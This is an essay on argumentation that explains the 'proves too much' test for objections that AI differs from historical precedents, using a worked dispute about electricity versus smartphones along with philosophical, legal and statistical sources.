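# When an objection that "AI is different" proves too much

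## Precedents, differences and arguments that prove too much

People trying to predict what artificial intelligence (AI) will do often reason from precedents, which are past or familiar cases such as human evolution, dog breeding, the spread of electricity and the control of nuclear weapons. The usual reply is that AI is different from the precedent. This is always true in some respect, because no two cases are alike in every way. To apply the proves-too-much test to such a reply, one asks whether the cited difference would also weaken other precedents, including those the objector relies on.

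Suppose an economist argues that firms will take decades to reorganise around AI because factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. An engineer replies that "AI is different" because it is software, whereas electricity needed wires and new buildings. She expects most firms to change how they work within five years. When the economist asks why so soon, she points to smartphones, which she says took about that long to change daily life.

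The economist uses the spread of electricity as a precedent for his claim that firms will take decades to adapt to AI. This claim is the conclusion at issue, the specific claim about AI that the precedent has to support. The engineer's cited difference is that AI spreads without wires and new buildings. She bases her own view on smartphones, which are her preferred precedent. People often leave their preferred precedent unstated, and the engineer named hers only because the economist asked.

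### The form of an argument from precedent

The economist's argument has three lines:

1. AI resembles electricity in the ways that matter.
2. Factories took decades to adapt to electricity.
3. So firms will probably take decades to adapt to AI.

The argument from electricity to slow adaptation has a general form: a precedent had some property, AI resembles the precedent in the ways that matter, so AI probably has the property too. An opponent can challenge the first premise by disputing the history. Citing a difference between AI and the precedent challenges only the second premise.

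The most important words there are "in the ways that matter", and some accounts of analogy leave them out. *By Parity of Reasoning* (Woods and Hudak, 1989) discusses one such account, which runs roughly as follows: objects O₁ to Oₙ share the properties P₂ to Pₖ; objects O₂ to Oₙ also have the property P₁; so O₁ probably has P₁. (Here O₁ would be AI, O₂ electricity and P₁ slow adaptation.) Woods and Hudak object that nothing in this schema connects the shared properties with the new one. A person could accept both premises without accepting the conclusion, and there would be no contradiction.

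Woods and Hudak's remedy is to treat an analogy as an argument about two other arguments, which they call arguing by parity of reasoning. Suppose the first argument is that electric motors paid off only after managers had redesigned the factory, and redesign is slow, so the gains came slowly. The second is that AI will pay off only after managers have redesigned the firm, which is also slow, so its gains will come slowly too. The two arguments have the same structure, so anyone who accepts the first but rejects the second needs to give a reason. Woods and Hudak allow that their account may fit only some analogical arguments, though they think these would still be a large and important class.

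### When a difference counts

Electricity differs from AI in countless ways. It kills people who touch the wire, for one thing, and nobody thinks that this bears on how fast firms will take up AI. Woods and Hudak turn the point into a requirement. Dissimilarity does not suffice for disanalogy, they write; the dissimilarity has to be relevant, and the person who cites it has to show that it affects the validity of the argument. Arguments from precedent yield only probable conclusions, so in disputes about AI the requirement comes to this: a difference is a disanalogy if it weakens the step from the precedent to the conclusion at issue. (Woods and Hudak's general account covers inductive strength as well as strict deductive validity, so this loosening does them no violence.)

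Woods and Hudak give the example of a father who gives pocket money to Bobby, one of his two young sons, and so should give some to Billy too. They write out the argument's hidden premise, that other things are equal between the boys, and then say what would defeat the argument, which is that Bobby is good and Billy is naughty. The naughtiness matters because it makes that premise false. If Billy were merely taller, the premise would still hold and he would still have a claim to the money. Woods and Hudak are reluctant to call even the naughtiness a failure of the analogy, since they place the fault in the premise. But the label matters less here than the procedure, which is to write down the premises the argument depends on and then check whether the difference removes any of them.

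Woods and Hudak do something similar with Judith Jarvis Thomson's famous thought experiment. You wake to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a dying violinist. Thomson argued that you may disconnect yourself, and that by the same reasoning a woman may end a pregnancy that began in rape. Woods and Hudak list the features on which the verdict about the violinist seems to rest. For example, you never consented, nobody knows how long the arrangement will last, and it restricts your movement and threatens your livelihood. They find that pregnancy in general lacks most of the listed features and conclude that the analogy fails as it stands. Many readers will dispute the list, and Woods and Hudak concede that a defender could revise it, though they doubt that this would rescue the argument. But such a dispute is properly about which features affect the verdict.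 The list omits the fact that the violinist is a musician, which is also a difference but has no bearing on whether you may disconnect yourself.

By this standard the engineer has made a decent start. Her objection seriously weakens the economist's first line if wiring and building work caused most of the delay with electricity, since AI needs neither. If most of the delay came from managers having to learn a new way of organising work, they would have to do the same with software, and her difference is a weak disanalogy or none at all. The strength of her objection also depends on the economist's conclusion. If he had argued only that AI will end up in nearly every industry, as electricity did, the absence of wires would hardly have weakened his argument.

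The engineer's reply depends on a general rule that she hasn't stated, called the covering principle of her objection. Without such a rule, the fact that electricity needed wires and buildings doesn't show that we can learn nothing about AI from electricity. A covering principle has the form "we can learn nothing, or less, about the conclusion at issue from any case that differs from AI in this way". Hers would be that we can learn nothing about how fast firms will adapt to AI from any technology that needed new physical equipment.

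### Proving too much

An argument proves too much when its reasoning would also establish something false, or something that its user rejects. *The vnerring and vnerrable church* (1675), by I. S., answered a sermon by Andrew Sall, a former Jesuit turned Protestant minister. I. S. hoped that Sall had not forgotten a maxim of the schools, *argumentum multum probans nihil probat* (an argument that proves much proves nothing). By "much" he meant more than the disputant claims, or could claim, to prove. He expected a man of Jesuit training to know the saying already, so it must be older than his book. The clergyman John Williams used the English phrase in a 1696 lecture, where he held that a way of arguing that "proves too much, and goes too far" serves no better than one that falls short.

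In *On Proving Too Much*, the philosopher Mizrahi collects later definitions from nineteenth-century textbooks. Coppée, in 1850, required the extra conclusion to be absurd, while Gilbart, in 1857, required only that the argument also prove points "that neither of the disputants admit to be true". Gilbart's version suits disputes about AI better, because it is hard to show that a forecast is absurd and much easier to find out what the other person believes.

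Scott Alexander gave a modern statement in *Proving Too Much*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex in April 2013. In his example, someone tells you that you cannot be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. Alexander answers that nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either, so the same argument would forbid you to disbelieve in Bigfoot. The original claim assumes that one may not disbelieve what one cannot disprove, and a speaker who disbelieves in Bigfoot does not really hold that rule. Alexander likes the move because it can expose a bad argument quickly, before anyone has untangled the premises.

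Alexander's opening sentence confused some readers because it described the fallacy as something the challenger does. One asked why he called it a fallacy when it looked like a valid technique. Alexander agreed in the comments that the name is confusing. He explained that the fallacy is having an argument that proves too much, and the technique is pointing this out. Another commenter on Slate Star Codex explained that if A implies both B, which the arguer wants to prove, and C, which is false, then A is false and the argument for B fails. B may still be true for other reasons, so the Bigfoot reply doesn't show whether God exists. A third commenter observed that the charge shows that an argument has a flaw, but not where it is.

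Mizrahi distinguishes three things a critic might mean by saying that an argument proves too much. In each case the critic gives a parallel argument that applies the same reasoning to a different subject and reaches a false or implausible conclusion. The critic may then infer that the original argument has a false premise, that its form is invalid, or, more modestly, that its premises give inconclusive support. Gaunilo, an eleventh-century monk, used such an argument against Anselm's proof that God must exist because God is the greatest conceivable being. Gaunilo replied that the same steps would prove the existence of a perfect island. On Mizrahi's analysis, the island argument could count against Anselm's premises or against the form of his argument, and the critic ought to decide which.

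The engineer's objection threatens one of her own premises. Factories had to build every smartphone, so smartphones needed new physical equipment too, and if such cases provide no evidence, neither do smartphones. She has to give up the covering principle, give up smartphones as evidence, or find a narrower principle that separates them from electricity. If she softens the principle so that such cases provide weaker evidence, she must discount smartphones along with electricity, which weakens the support for both her forecast and the economist's.

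*Proving Too Much*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, says that an argument proves too much when one can extend it to false things "just as easily or naturally" as to true ones. Its example is an objection to genetic engineering that appeals to the Nazis, which extends to vegetables because Hitler ate them. A critic who has to twist the engineer's words to make them cover smartphones has not shown that the engineer's argument proves too much.

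### Fully general counterarguments

Some arguments, called fully general counterarguments, can be used to dismiss any conclusion a person dislikes. According to an entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, having such an argument leads to irrationality because it lets people avoid changing their minds when new evidence arrives.

The term goes back to *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, an April 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI. Yudkowsky describes a man who had learned that experts are overconfident. The man concluded that nobody can trust experts and that he would rather assume things will go on as they have in the past. He then made a long and shaky extrapolation of his own. Yudkowsky later told him about research on disconfirmation bias, the habit of working harder to attack unwelcome arguments than welcome ones, and about how clever people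 argue themselves into error. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man didn't like, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without naming a flaw in any argument.

The first half of the story resembles disputes about AI more than the second half does. The man had a reason to doubt forecasts, and he applied it to other people's forecasts but forgot it when he made his own.

In *Seq Rerun Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a later LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter suggests that knowledge of biases seems much easier to abuse in this way than knowledge of mathematics, because some bias will always appear to fit one's opponent, whether or not the accusation is true. Differences between AI and everything else are similarly plentiful, and a person who knows a lot about AI can cite more of them.

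A fully general counterargument, which can be used against any claim, always proves too much, as a commenter remarks under the LessWrong post *List of Fully General Counterarguments*. But an argument can prove too much without being fully general, because it only has to support one conclusion that it should not. For example, the rule that one may not disbelieve what one cannot disprove would wrongly forbid disbelief in Bigfoot, but nobody could use it to dismiss a claim about tomorrow's trains.

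The objection that "AI is different", with nothing added, can be raised against any precedent, because AI differs from every precedent in some way. That makes it almost fully general, except that it can't be used against evidence that involves no precedent, such as measurements of AI systems themselves. Once the engineer names a specific difference, her objection applies to fewer precedents. Her point about wires and buildings may be right, but it doesn't apply to a precedent that needed neither.

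So the generality of an argument is only a reason for suspicion. Commenters on the *List of Fully General Counterarguments* point out that one's opponent may in fact be a very clever arguer. One of them adds that people who predict from similar past cases also have a general argument, because they choose which cases to call similar. The list even includes the accusation that one's opponent is using fully general counterarguments. Neither the economist nor the engineer can settle much by accusing the other of a bad habit. They have to look at what someone who makes the particular objection is committed to.

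The proves-too-much test consists of stating the general principle behind an objection and applying it to every precedent, including the one the objector prefers. If the principle rules out a precedent that the objector wants to keep, the objection proves too much.

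## How the test is run, step by step

In full, the proves-too-much test has six steps:

1. Fix the conclusion at issue.
2. State the cited difference.
3. Write out the covering principle.
4. List the precedents in play, including the objector's preferred precedent.
5. Mark the ones that the covering principle defeats.
6. Read the result.

The engineer and the economist followed most of these steps without noticing. Steps 1 and 3 need the most care, because a mistake in either changes every step after it.

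### Fixing the conclusion

A difference can weaken a particular inference from a precedent, but not the precedent as a whole. In an online exchange about whether biological risk is a good analogy for AI risk, one participant wrote that he thought the differences mattered more than the similarities. His critic replied that this had no clear meaning, and asked whether the two of them were more alike or more different. Two men are nearly identical in a discussion of the heart and blood vessels across the animal kingdom, but they may have little in common in a discussion of which films they like. Nobody can judge a difference until someone says what the comparison is for. The first participant answered that he was warning against careless comparisons he kept hearing. That is reasonable, but the warning works better if it names the careless inference.

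The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, made the same point with three glasses. Two hold colourless liquids, one water and the other hydrochloric acid. The third holds water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The two colourless liquids look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the two glasses of water together.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics often object that AI is digital and hard to detect. This objection is serious if someone argues that international inspectors could police AI because they police nuclear material, since inspectors need something to find.

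The same objection does little to weaken a lesson that Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's account, draw from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals won't think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Rivals can resent an unfair agreement whether or not anyone can detect AI. Hatz also reports that Ord, noting that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, warns AI developers not to count on secrecy to give them time for last-minute safety work. If anything, the cited difference strengthens Ord's inference, because digital files are easier to copy than paper ones.

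Hatz adds that many of these works use the nuclear case in ways that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Some borrow its vocabulary for describing rivalry between states. Others look for policies that would fail if governments tried them on AI, and differences between the two technologies help explain why.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes the textbook guideline that an analogy is more plausible when its conclusion is weaker. This is a good reason to write the conclusion down before anyone objects. Otherwise the engineer can attack a bolder claim than the economist made, or the economist can respond to her objection by weakening "firms will take decades" to "firms will take a while" and then say the objection doesn't apply.

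### Writing out the principle

The cited difference should be specific enough to check in other cases. "AI is software" states the engineer's difference poorly because it leaves out why software speeds things up. "AI spreads without new wires and buildings" is better because we can check whether any other technology needed them.

The covering principle is harder to identify because people seldom state it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of whose guests talk about AI. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one supporting premise unstated. Speakers stated about 91% of their premises about current facts but only just over two-thirds of their causal premises. Covering principles are probably more like the causal premises, since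 they concern what makes one thing a guide to another. Koçak and colleagues filled the gaps by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent, and a person running the test has to do much the same.

Lawyers have long done this. Brewer (1996), in *Exemplary Reasoning*, calls the legal counterpart of a covering principle a "disanalogy-warranting rule" and finds one in *Mills v. Wyman*, a Massachusetts contract case. A stranger had cared for a dangerously ill young man, whose father afterwards promised to repay the expenses but then broke the promise. Earlier judges had written that a moral obligation was enough to make a promise enforceable, and Chief Judge Parker agreed that the father had one. But Parker noticed that all the earlier cases had also involved a valid legal obligation, which the law had later cancelled. The usual example was a bankrupt who promises to pay an old debt after the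 court has discharged it. The father had never legally owed the stranger anything, so the court refused to enforce his promise.

Parker's rule was that a moral obligation makes a promise enforceable only when such a cancelled legal obligation underlies it. Once he had written the rule down, anyone could check it against the earlier decisions, and it didn't require overturning any of them. Brewer also separates the rule from its rationale, which explains and justifies the rule. The engineer needs both, and the rationale for her rule about new physical equipment is that installing it caused the delay.

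A critic who writes out the principle for the engineer should pick the weakest one that would still support her objection, and let her correct it. If she meant only that electricity tells us less, a critic who writes "nothing" will refute something she never thought. (Some people deny that an objector needs any such principle.)

### Listing and marking the precedents

The list in step 4 has to include precedents from both sides, and people tend to remember only the ones they dislike. *Against most AI risk analogies*, a forum post that criticises the comparison between AI and human evolution, notes that many people who worry about AI already find fault with other comparisons, such as "it's like a toaster" and "it's like Google Maps". It quotes Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, as objecting to the Google Maps comparison because people don't produce AI systems in the same way. Someone could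 turn this objection into the covering principle that we can learn little about how AI will behave from anything that came about in a different way. That principle rules out Google Maps, but it also rules out evolution and dog breeding. To keep those two, the person would have to say which difference in production matters. It may be that programmers designed Google Maps part by part, whereas nobody designed wolves or dogs that way. This narrower principle would rule out Google Maps but not evolution or breeding.

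One can find the objector's preferred precedent by asking where their own forecast comes from, as the economist did. If it comes from measurements or theory, there may be no preferred precedent to list, but one can still run the test with any other precedent the objector accepts.

Marking the list sometimes means returning to step 1. Koçak and colleagues compare two AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who gave separate interviews. LeCun thinks that catastrophic risks from AI are manageable, partly because countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. One of his premises is that existential risks allow no second chance, whereas people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity. He wasn't answering LeCun, but the difference he points out would make a good objection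 to LeCun's precedent. The covering principle would be that we can learn little from fields where people could recover from their mistakes.

Yampolskiy's argument also relies on the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept a complex piece of ordinary software free of bugs indefinitely. Programmers recover from bugs all the time, so the principle seems to defeat his own precedent.

It does so only if we forget what each precedent is meant to show. LeCun uses the history of countermeasures to argue that society will cope when something goes wrong, and that argument depends heavily on whether people can recover. Yampolskiy uses the history of software to argue that something will go wrong. Being able to fix a bug afterwards doesn't make it less likely to occur. It may make bugs more likely if companies that can send out a fix next week test less carefully, and in that case the history of software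 is slightly weaker evidence for his conclusion. But Yampolskiy can still rely on most of that history if he applies the principle only to conclusions about coping.

The engineer's case is simpler. Suppose she and the economist add double-entry bookkeeping to their list. It took centuries to spread across Europe, even though merchants needed only pen and paper for it. The table applies three covering principles to the list. Under each principle, if a precedent fits the description in its column heading, we can learn nothing from it about how fast firms will adapt to AI.

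| Precedent | Needed new physical equipment | Made firms rebuild their premises | Lies in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (the economist's) | falls | falls | falls |
| Smartphones (the engineer's) | falls | stands | falls |
| Double-entry bookkeeping | stands | stands | falls |

If only the disputed precedent falls, as in the middle column, the objection passes. The engineer can hold the principle and keep smartphones. She may still be wrong about electricity, because passing doesn't show that rebuilding caused the delay. If her preferred precedent falls along with the disputed one, as under "needed new physical equipment", her position is inconsistent as she has stated it. If everything falls, as in the last column, she has no precedent left from which to get her five years. (If the disputed precedent survives, the objection has missed its target and there is no need to look further.)

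### What the objector can do next

An objector can withdraw the objection if it also rules out the precedent they prefer. The engineer would then have to answer the economist another way, for instance by disputing his account of the history.

She can also narrow the difference, as she does by moving from "needed new physical equipment" to "made firms rebuild their premises". Courts do this constantly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a trustee who wrongly gives away trust property. A court rules that a recipient who paid nothing must return it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan, and the court lets the recipient keep it. The later court may add any condition as long as it keeps the factors in the earlier ruling and its narrower ruling would still support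 the earlier result.

The engineer has less freedom than a court, which has authority over the law, because she has no authority over how fast firms adapt. Her narrower principle must still rule out electricity as a precedent but not smartphones, and she needs some reason to think it true. "Made firms rebuild their premises" is plausible because owners put off rebuilding until the old factory wears out. "Began before 1950" would separate the two precedents just as well, but she would have to explain why the date matters. Narrowing the principle can also help the economist. The new principle doesn't rule out bookkeeping, which the economist may welcome because it suggests that a new way of working can spread slowly even when it needs almost no equipment. The engineer would need a separate objection to that.

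She can also say that the difference is a reason to give precedents somewhat less weight, but she then has to give smartphones less weight too. Or she can give up all precedents and defend her five-year figure on other grounds.

### Differences that hold of every precedent

The simplest failures are objections such as "AI is new" and "those cases are in the past". The encyclopedia's entry on legal precedent notes that no two cases are identical, because they differ at least in when or where they happened. If that were enough to set a precedent aside, no court could follow one. The last column of the table has the same problem, since one can fill it in without knowing anything about electricity, smartphones or bookkeeping.

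If "AI is new" means that AI was recently invented, the same was true of electricity in 1890. If it means that AI is unlike anything that came before, that is true in some respect, but it is also true of everything else. Someone could have raised the same objection in 1830 against any forecast about railways. A difference that can be claimed for any subject gives no reason to favour one precedent over another, so the engineer can't use it to prefer smartphones to electricity.

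A claim such as "AI may become more intelligent than people" also separates AI from every past technology, but nobody could have said it of the railways, and it may well bear on some conclusions. The engineer may use it if she accepts that it applies to smartphones as well.

Goodman jokes that the future will be like the past, though he isn't sure in what way. Whatever happens will resemble the past somehow. If the measurements so far lie on a straight line, the next one may continue the line, but any other value would also lie on some curve through the earlier points. Saying that the future will be like the past is therefore safe, and so is saying that it will be different, but neither claim helps us choose between forecasts.

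Goodman shows that we can't choose between precedents by counting how many ways each differs from AI, if every property counts equally. If we treat a property as the group of things that have it, a world containing only AI, electricity and smartphones has seven possible groups. AI shares two of them with electricity (the pair and the whole trio) and two with smartphones. In a world of *n* things there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups, and any two things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Each also belongs to 2ⁿ⁻² groups that exclude the other. By this count, AI differs from electricity exactly as much as it differs from smartphones or anything else.

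The properties therefore need weights, and Goodman warns that their importance changes whenever the context or our interests change. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, likewise finds the legal maxim that courts should treat like cases alike nearly empty without a test of relevance.

### Discounting precedents in numbers

An objector may accept all this and reply that she never meant to throw out any precedent, only to give precedents less weight because AI is new. This idea has support from David Hume, whom Woods and Hudak quote as holding that past experience loses force when people apply it to cases that are not exactly alike, but may keep enough to support a probable conclusion.

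Statisticians who run clinical trials can formally discount data from an earlier trial when they doubt that its patients are comparable with the new ones. They raise the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains that the power works like a fraction of the old patients. At a power of 0.5, 200 earlier patients count as 100. They don't count at all at a power of 0, and they count in full at a power of 1.

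The same device works for precedents if one measures evidence in bits. Each bit of evidence for a claim doubles the odds in its favour, so three bits multiply them by eight. Evidence against the claim gets a minus sign, and one can add the bits of independent pieces of evidence. Raising a piece of evidence to the power 0.5 halves its bits, so odds of 8 to 1 become about 2.8 to 1 (the square root of 8), not 4 to 1.

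In an invented example, someone starts at even odds on a claim about AI and knows two independent precedents. Precedent A favors the claim 8 to 1 (+3 bits), and Precedent B counts against it 4 to 1 (−2 bits).

| Treatment | A | B | Net | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count both in full | +3 | −2 | +1 | 2 to 1 for |
| Halve A only | +1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | about 1.4 to 1 against |
| Halve both | +1.5 | −1 | +0.5 | about 1.4 to 1 for |
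| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | even |

An objector who dislikes the claim can make the evidence favour the other side by halving A. But if she halves A because AI is new, the same reason applies to B, and once she has halved both, the evidence favours the claim again.

This holds for any number of precedents. Suppose they contribute *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ bits, each positive or negative, which add up to *N*. An equal discount multiplies every contribution by the same factor *k*, from 0 to 1, so the new sum is *kN*. Because *k* is not negative, the discount can shrink the net evidence from precedents, or erase it if *k* is 0, but cannot reverse its direction.

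Discounting every precedent can still change someone's mind about the claim if she had other reasons to doubt it. Suppose she starts at 3 to 2 against instead of even odds. With both precedents in full, she ends at 4 to 3 in favour. With both halved, she ends very slightly against, at about 1.06 to 1. The precedents still favour the claim, but they no longer outweigh her initial doubts. So an objector with a strong independent argument against the claim can consistently discount every precedent and keep her view, but she can't say that the precedents now support it.

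Unequal discounts can reverse the balance of evidence, sometimes rightly. In the example, the balance turns against the claim when A's weight falls below two-thirds of B's. To justify such a discount, the objector needs a difference that weakens the step from A to the conclusion more than the step from B. The engineer may have one if rebuilding caused most of the delay with electricity and smartphone buyers had nothing to rebuild. She could then discount electricity heavily and smartphones lightly.

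Trial statisticians need reasons of this kind too. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes the power as a measure of how closely one expects the old data to agree with the new, and says it can be hard to choose. According to Xtalks' *FDA Draft Guidance Sets Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, the US Food and Drug Administration wants researchers who borrow outside data to assess its relevance and quality, including differences in the patients and changes in the standard of care. The agency also emphasises checking how a trial design behaves under different assumptions. People arguing about AI could likewise try several weights and report the weight at which their conclusion changes.

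It is better to set the weights before checking which way each precedent points. In the invented example, someone who chose the weights afterwards could get any answer from 8 to 1 for the claim to 4 to 1 against it.

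## The view that the test refutes the objection

The engineer's objection to electricity failed the test because the rule behind it would also exclude smartphones. On the view most favourable to the test, this refutes her objection, so she must change or drop it. Philosophers who study argument have given good reasons for this view. Most of their examples come from disputes about God, abortion and drugs, where people often rebut each other in this way.

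### Refuting one argument with another

*Refutation by Parallel Argument* (Juthe 2008) describes three ways of attacking a bad argument, taken from a textbook by Edward Damer. The first is to write out the argument's missing premise. In Damer's example, Jason says that the college orchestra played a Mahler symphony terribly because it didn't play it as Mahler intended. He is assuming that no performance can be good if it departs from the composer's intention, and he may want to withdraw the argument once he sees this in writing. The second is to give a counterexample to a general claim in the argument. The third is to construct a parallel argument that is plainly bad.

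Juthe's own example concerns moral principles. Someone argues that there probably are none, because even rational people don't agree on what they are. A critic replies that people also fail to agree on the exact height of mountains, which is no reason to think that mountains have no height. Like Woods and Hudak, Juthe treats this as an analogy between two arguments. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

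1. Disagreement about the height of mountains is not a good enough reason to believe that mountains have no height.
2. Disagreement about moral principles plays the same part in the original argument as disagreement about heights plays in this one.
3. So disagreement about moral principles is not a good enough reason to believe that there are none.

According to Juthe, the strength of such a refutation depends on how clearly the two arguments are parallel, how clearly the premises of the parallel argument are true, and how clearly its conclusion is false. The mountain argument does very well on the last two but is weaker on the first, as Juthe expects an opponent to point out. People who disagree about a mountain's height still agree that it exists, and independent observers can check that it does, but they cannot check a moral principle in the same way.

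The economist makes a parallel argument by replacing the engineer's "electricity" with "smartphones": smartphones needed new physical equipment, so we can learn nothing from them about how fast firms will adapt to AI. The two arguments are clearly parallel, since only one word has changed, and the new premise is true. It is harder to say whether the conclusion is false.

Govier (1985), in *Logical Analogies*, describes the technique as copying the core of an argument and changing the inessential parts. She thinks it can sometimes refute an argument conclusively and that it works on inductive arguments as well as deductive ones. Its use on inductive arguments matters for disputes about AI, where precedents make a conclusion probable at best.

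One of her examples is the writer Norman Podhoretz's argument that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, because nearly all heroin addicts began with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all heroin addicts began by drinking water. Govier regards Podhoretz's inference from correlation to cause as broadly inductive, but the comparison with water still damages it. Marijuana is a drug and water isn't, but the argument as quoted doesn't use that difference. To rely on it, Podhoretz would have to add it as a premise and explain how it helps.

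### What the refutation leaves standing

Juthe insists that a parallel argument refutes only an argument, not its thesis. Heidelberger's reply doesn't show that marijuana is harmless, and the Bigfoot reply doesn't settle whether God exists. Likewise, the engineer may still be right that most firms will change within five years. The economist has removed one reason for ignoring electricity as a precedent, but to show that it is a good one, he still has to argue that AI resembles electricity in the ways that matter.

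A parallel argument can also succeed without showing where the mistake is. Juthe illustrates this with an argument for the existence of God that Henry Sidgwick set out but did not endorse. Its premises are that I always have most reason to do whatever will make me happiest in the long run, and that I always have most reason to do what morality requires. Without a moral government of the universe, the two would sometimes conflict. The conclusion is that there must be such a government, and so a god or something like one.

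J. L. Mackie answered with a story about a general. If the enemy are advancing in overwhelming strength, the general's army will be wiped out unless it withdraws. He must not let it be wiped out, and he must not withdraw, because withdrawing would let down his allies. He concludes that the enemy are not advancing in overwhelming strength.

The general's reasoning is clearly bad. Yet Sidgwick's argument looks valid, and Juthe reports that Sidgwick and Mackie both accepted its stated premises. Juthe thinks the hidden mistake is to suppose that facts about what it is rational to do can settle what the world is like. He adds that the example of the general would refute the argument even if nobody could state the mistake. The two arguments are so obviously alike that anyone who rejects the general's must also reject Sidgwick's.

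The economist's parallel argument likewise shows the engineer that her beliefs are inconsistent, but she has to find out by other means which one to give up.

### Arguing from the objector's own commitments

The economist's parallel argument concludes that the spread of smartphones is no evidence of how fast firms will adapt to AI. A reasonable person might well accept this, since smartphones spread largely because individuals bought them. The conclusion is therefore not absurd in the way that a mountain without height is, and the refutation looks weak by Juthe's third standard.

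It is much stronger against the engineer, because she has already said that smartphones are good evidence. Juthe describes a version of the method for this situation. Each person in a discussion has commitments, which include what they have asserted so far. The critic looks for a parallel argument whose premises the other person accepts and whose conclusion that person rejects, even if no one else would reject it.

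Juthe distinguishes this from catching someone in a contradiction. Suppose a man says that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. One reply is that he earlier wanted to ban every drug that shortens life, which points out a conflict between two of his claims. Another is that he could argue in the same way for legalising driving without a seat belt, because it is no more dangerous than hang gliding, which is legal. If he supports seat-belt laws, he rejects an argument just like his own.

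Juthe calls the man's fault in the seat-belt case "inconsequence", meaning that he judged two cases differently although there is no relevant difference between them. The man hasn't strictly contradicted himself, since he never said that every argument of this kind is good. But Juthe considers the rule against inconsequence even more basic to reasoning than the general law of non-contradiction, which some logicians claim to do without. He thinks there would be no point in talking to someone who admits that his argument is exactly like one everyone has agreed is circular, but denies that this is a reason to call his own circular and keeps using it.

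A reply that starts from the other person's beliefs can test their reasoning, even if it looks like a mere "you too". When the economist brings up smartphones, he is applying the reason the engineer gave. If needing new equipment makes a precedent worthless, then smartphones are worthless as a precedent, whoever is speaking. Her other beliefs affect only whether she can accept that result. By contrast, suppose she accuses him of choosing the precedent that suits him, and he answers that she does the same. Even if he is right, his answer gives her no reason to think he chose well.

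Nor does the economist have to think that smartphones are good evidence. Juthe calls this kind of reply a valid *ad hominem* argument, meaning that it rests on premises the opponent accepts and the speaker need not. (In everyday use, the term usually means a personal attack.)

The refutation applies only to people with the relevant commitments. The engineer's colleague might make the same objection to electricity and base her forecast on surveys of what firms are doing with AI now. She can then agree that smartphones are no evidence about AI without undermining her forecast.

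The critic also has to be right about what the other person accepts. In another of Juthe's examples, someone opposes active euthanasia because nobody can rule out that the patient would have come to find life worth living. An opponent replies that the same is true when doctors let a patient die. The reply works only if the first speaker accepts passive euthanasia and both mean the same thing by it. If she means only withholding aggressive treatment that would not help the patient, she can accept it and keep her argument.

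People seldom know each other's beliefs in this much detail. Juthe says a critic is therefore usually guessing that the other person, on reflection, will find the parallel argument's conclusion harder to believe than the original reasoning. It is safer to ask, as the economist did. A critic who assumes that every optimist relies on smartphones, or that every pessimist relies on evolution, may refute a position that nobody in the discussion holds.

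### Whether anyone has to state the principle

The economist could make his point in two ways. He could state the engineer's covering principle and show that smartphones fall under it, or he could compare electricity with smartphones and ask her why she treats them differently. Philosophers disagree about whether the second way is enough.

Waller, in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, defends the first. He holds that analogies in law and ethics have this form:

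1. You and I both accept judgement *a*.
2. Our likeliest reason for accepting it is that we hold principle *C*.
3. *C* also implies judgement *b*.
4. So we must accept *b* too, or be inconsistent.

Here *a* would be the engineer's judgement that electricity tells us nothing about AI, *C* her covering principle, and *b* the same judgement about smartphones. (The economist doesn't share her judgement about electricity, but for his purposes it is enough that she holds it.)

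Waller does not apply this scheme to predictions. If Alice and Barbara like the same films, food and poems, Alice may expect Barbara to enjoy Penelope Fitzgerald's novels. If Barbara hates them, Alice will be surprised, but Barbara hasn't been inconsistent. The economist's argument from electricity to AI is this sort of prediction. If firms adapted to AI in three years, he would be wrong, but nobody would have been inconsistent. The test, however, concerns how the engineer treats two pieces of evidence, and she can be inconsistent in that.

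Waller allows that two people who both find an analogy convincing may never need the principle, but people who disagree about whether some difference is trivial or fatal to the analogy do need it. Suppose someone says that Thomson's violinist is a bad analogy for pregnancy after rape because a woman is biologically related to the fetus, while you are not related to the violinist. Someone else says this is irrelevant. Waller expects them to keep asserting their intuitions more and more vehemently unless they ask why you may disconnect yourself from the violinist.

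Waller treats the principle as open to revision. He discusses a case by the philosopher John Martin Fischer, in which you have arranged to spend nine months alone in a mountain cabin. On the first day a starving stranger knocks at the door. Kidnappers have robbed him and left him in the wilderness, and he will die if you send him away. You have done nothing to take on a duty to him, just as you had done nothing to take on one to the violinist, but most people feel that you must let him in. Waller concludes that the original principle, that we need not save anyone unless we have taken on the duty, was too broad, and that a better one is that we need not let another person use our bodies unless we have taken on the duty. The engineer revised her principle in much the same way when she replaced "needed new physical equipment" with "made firms rebuild their premises".

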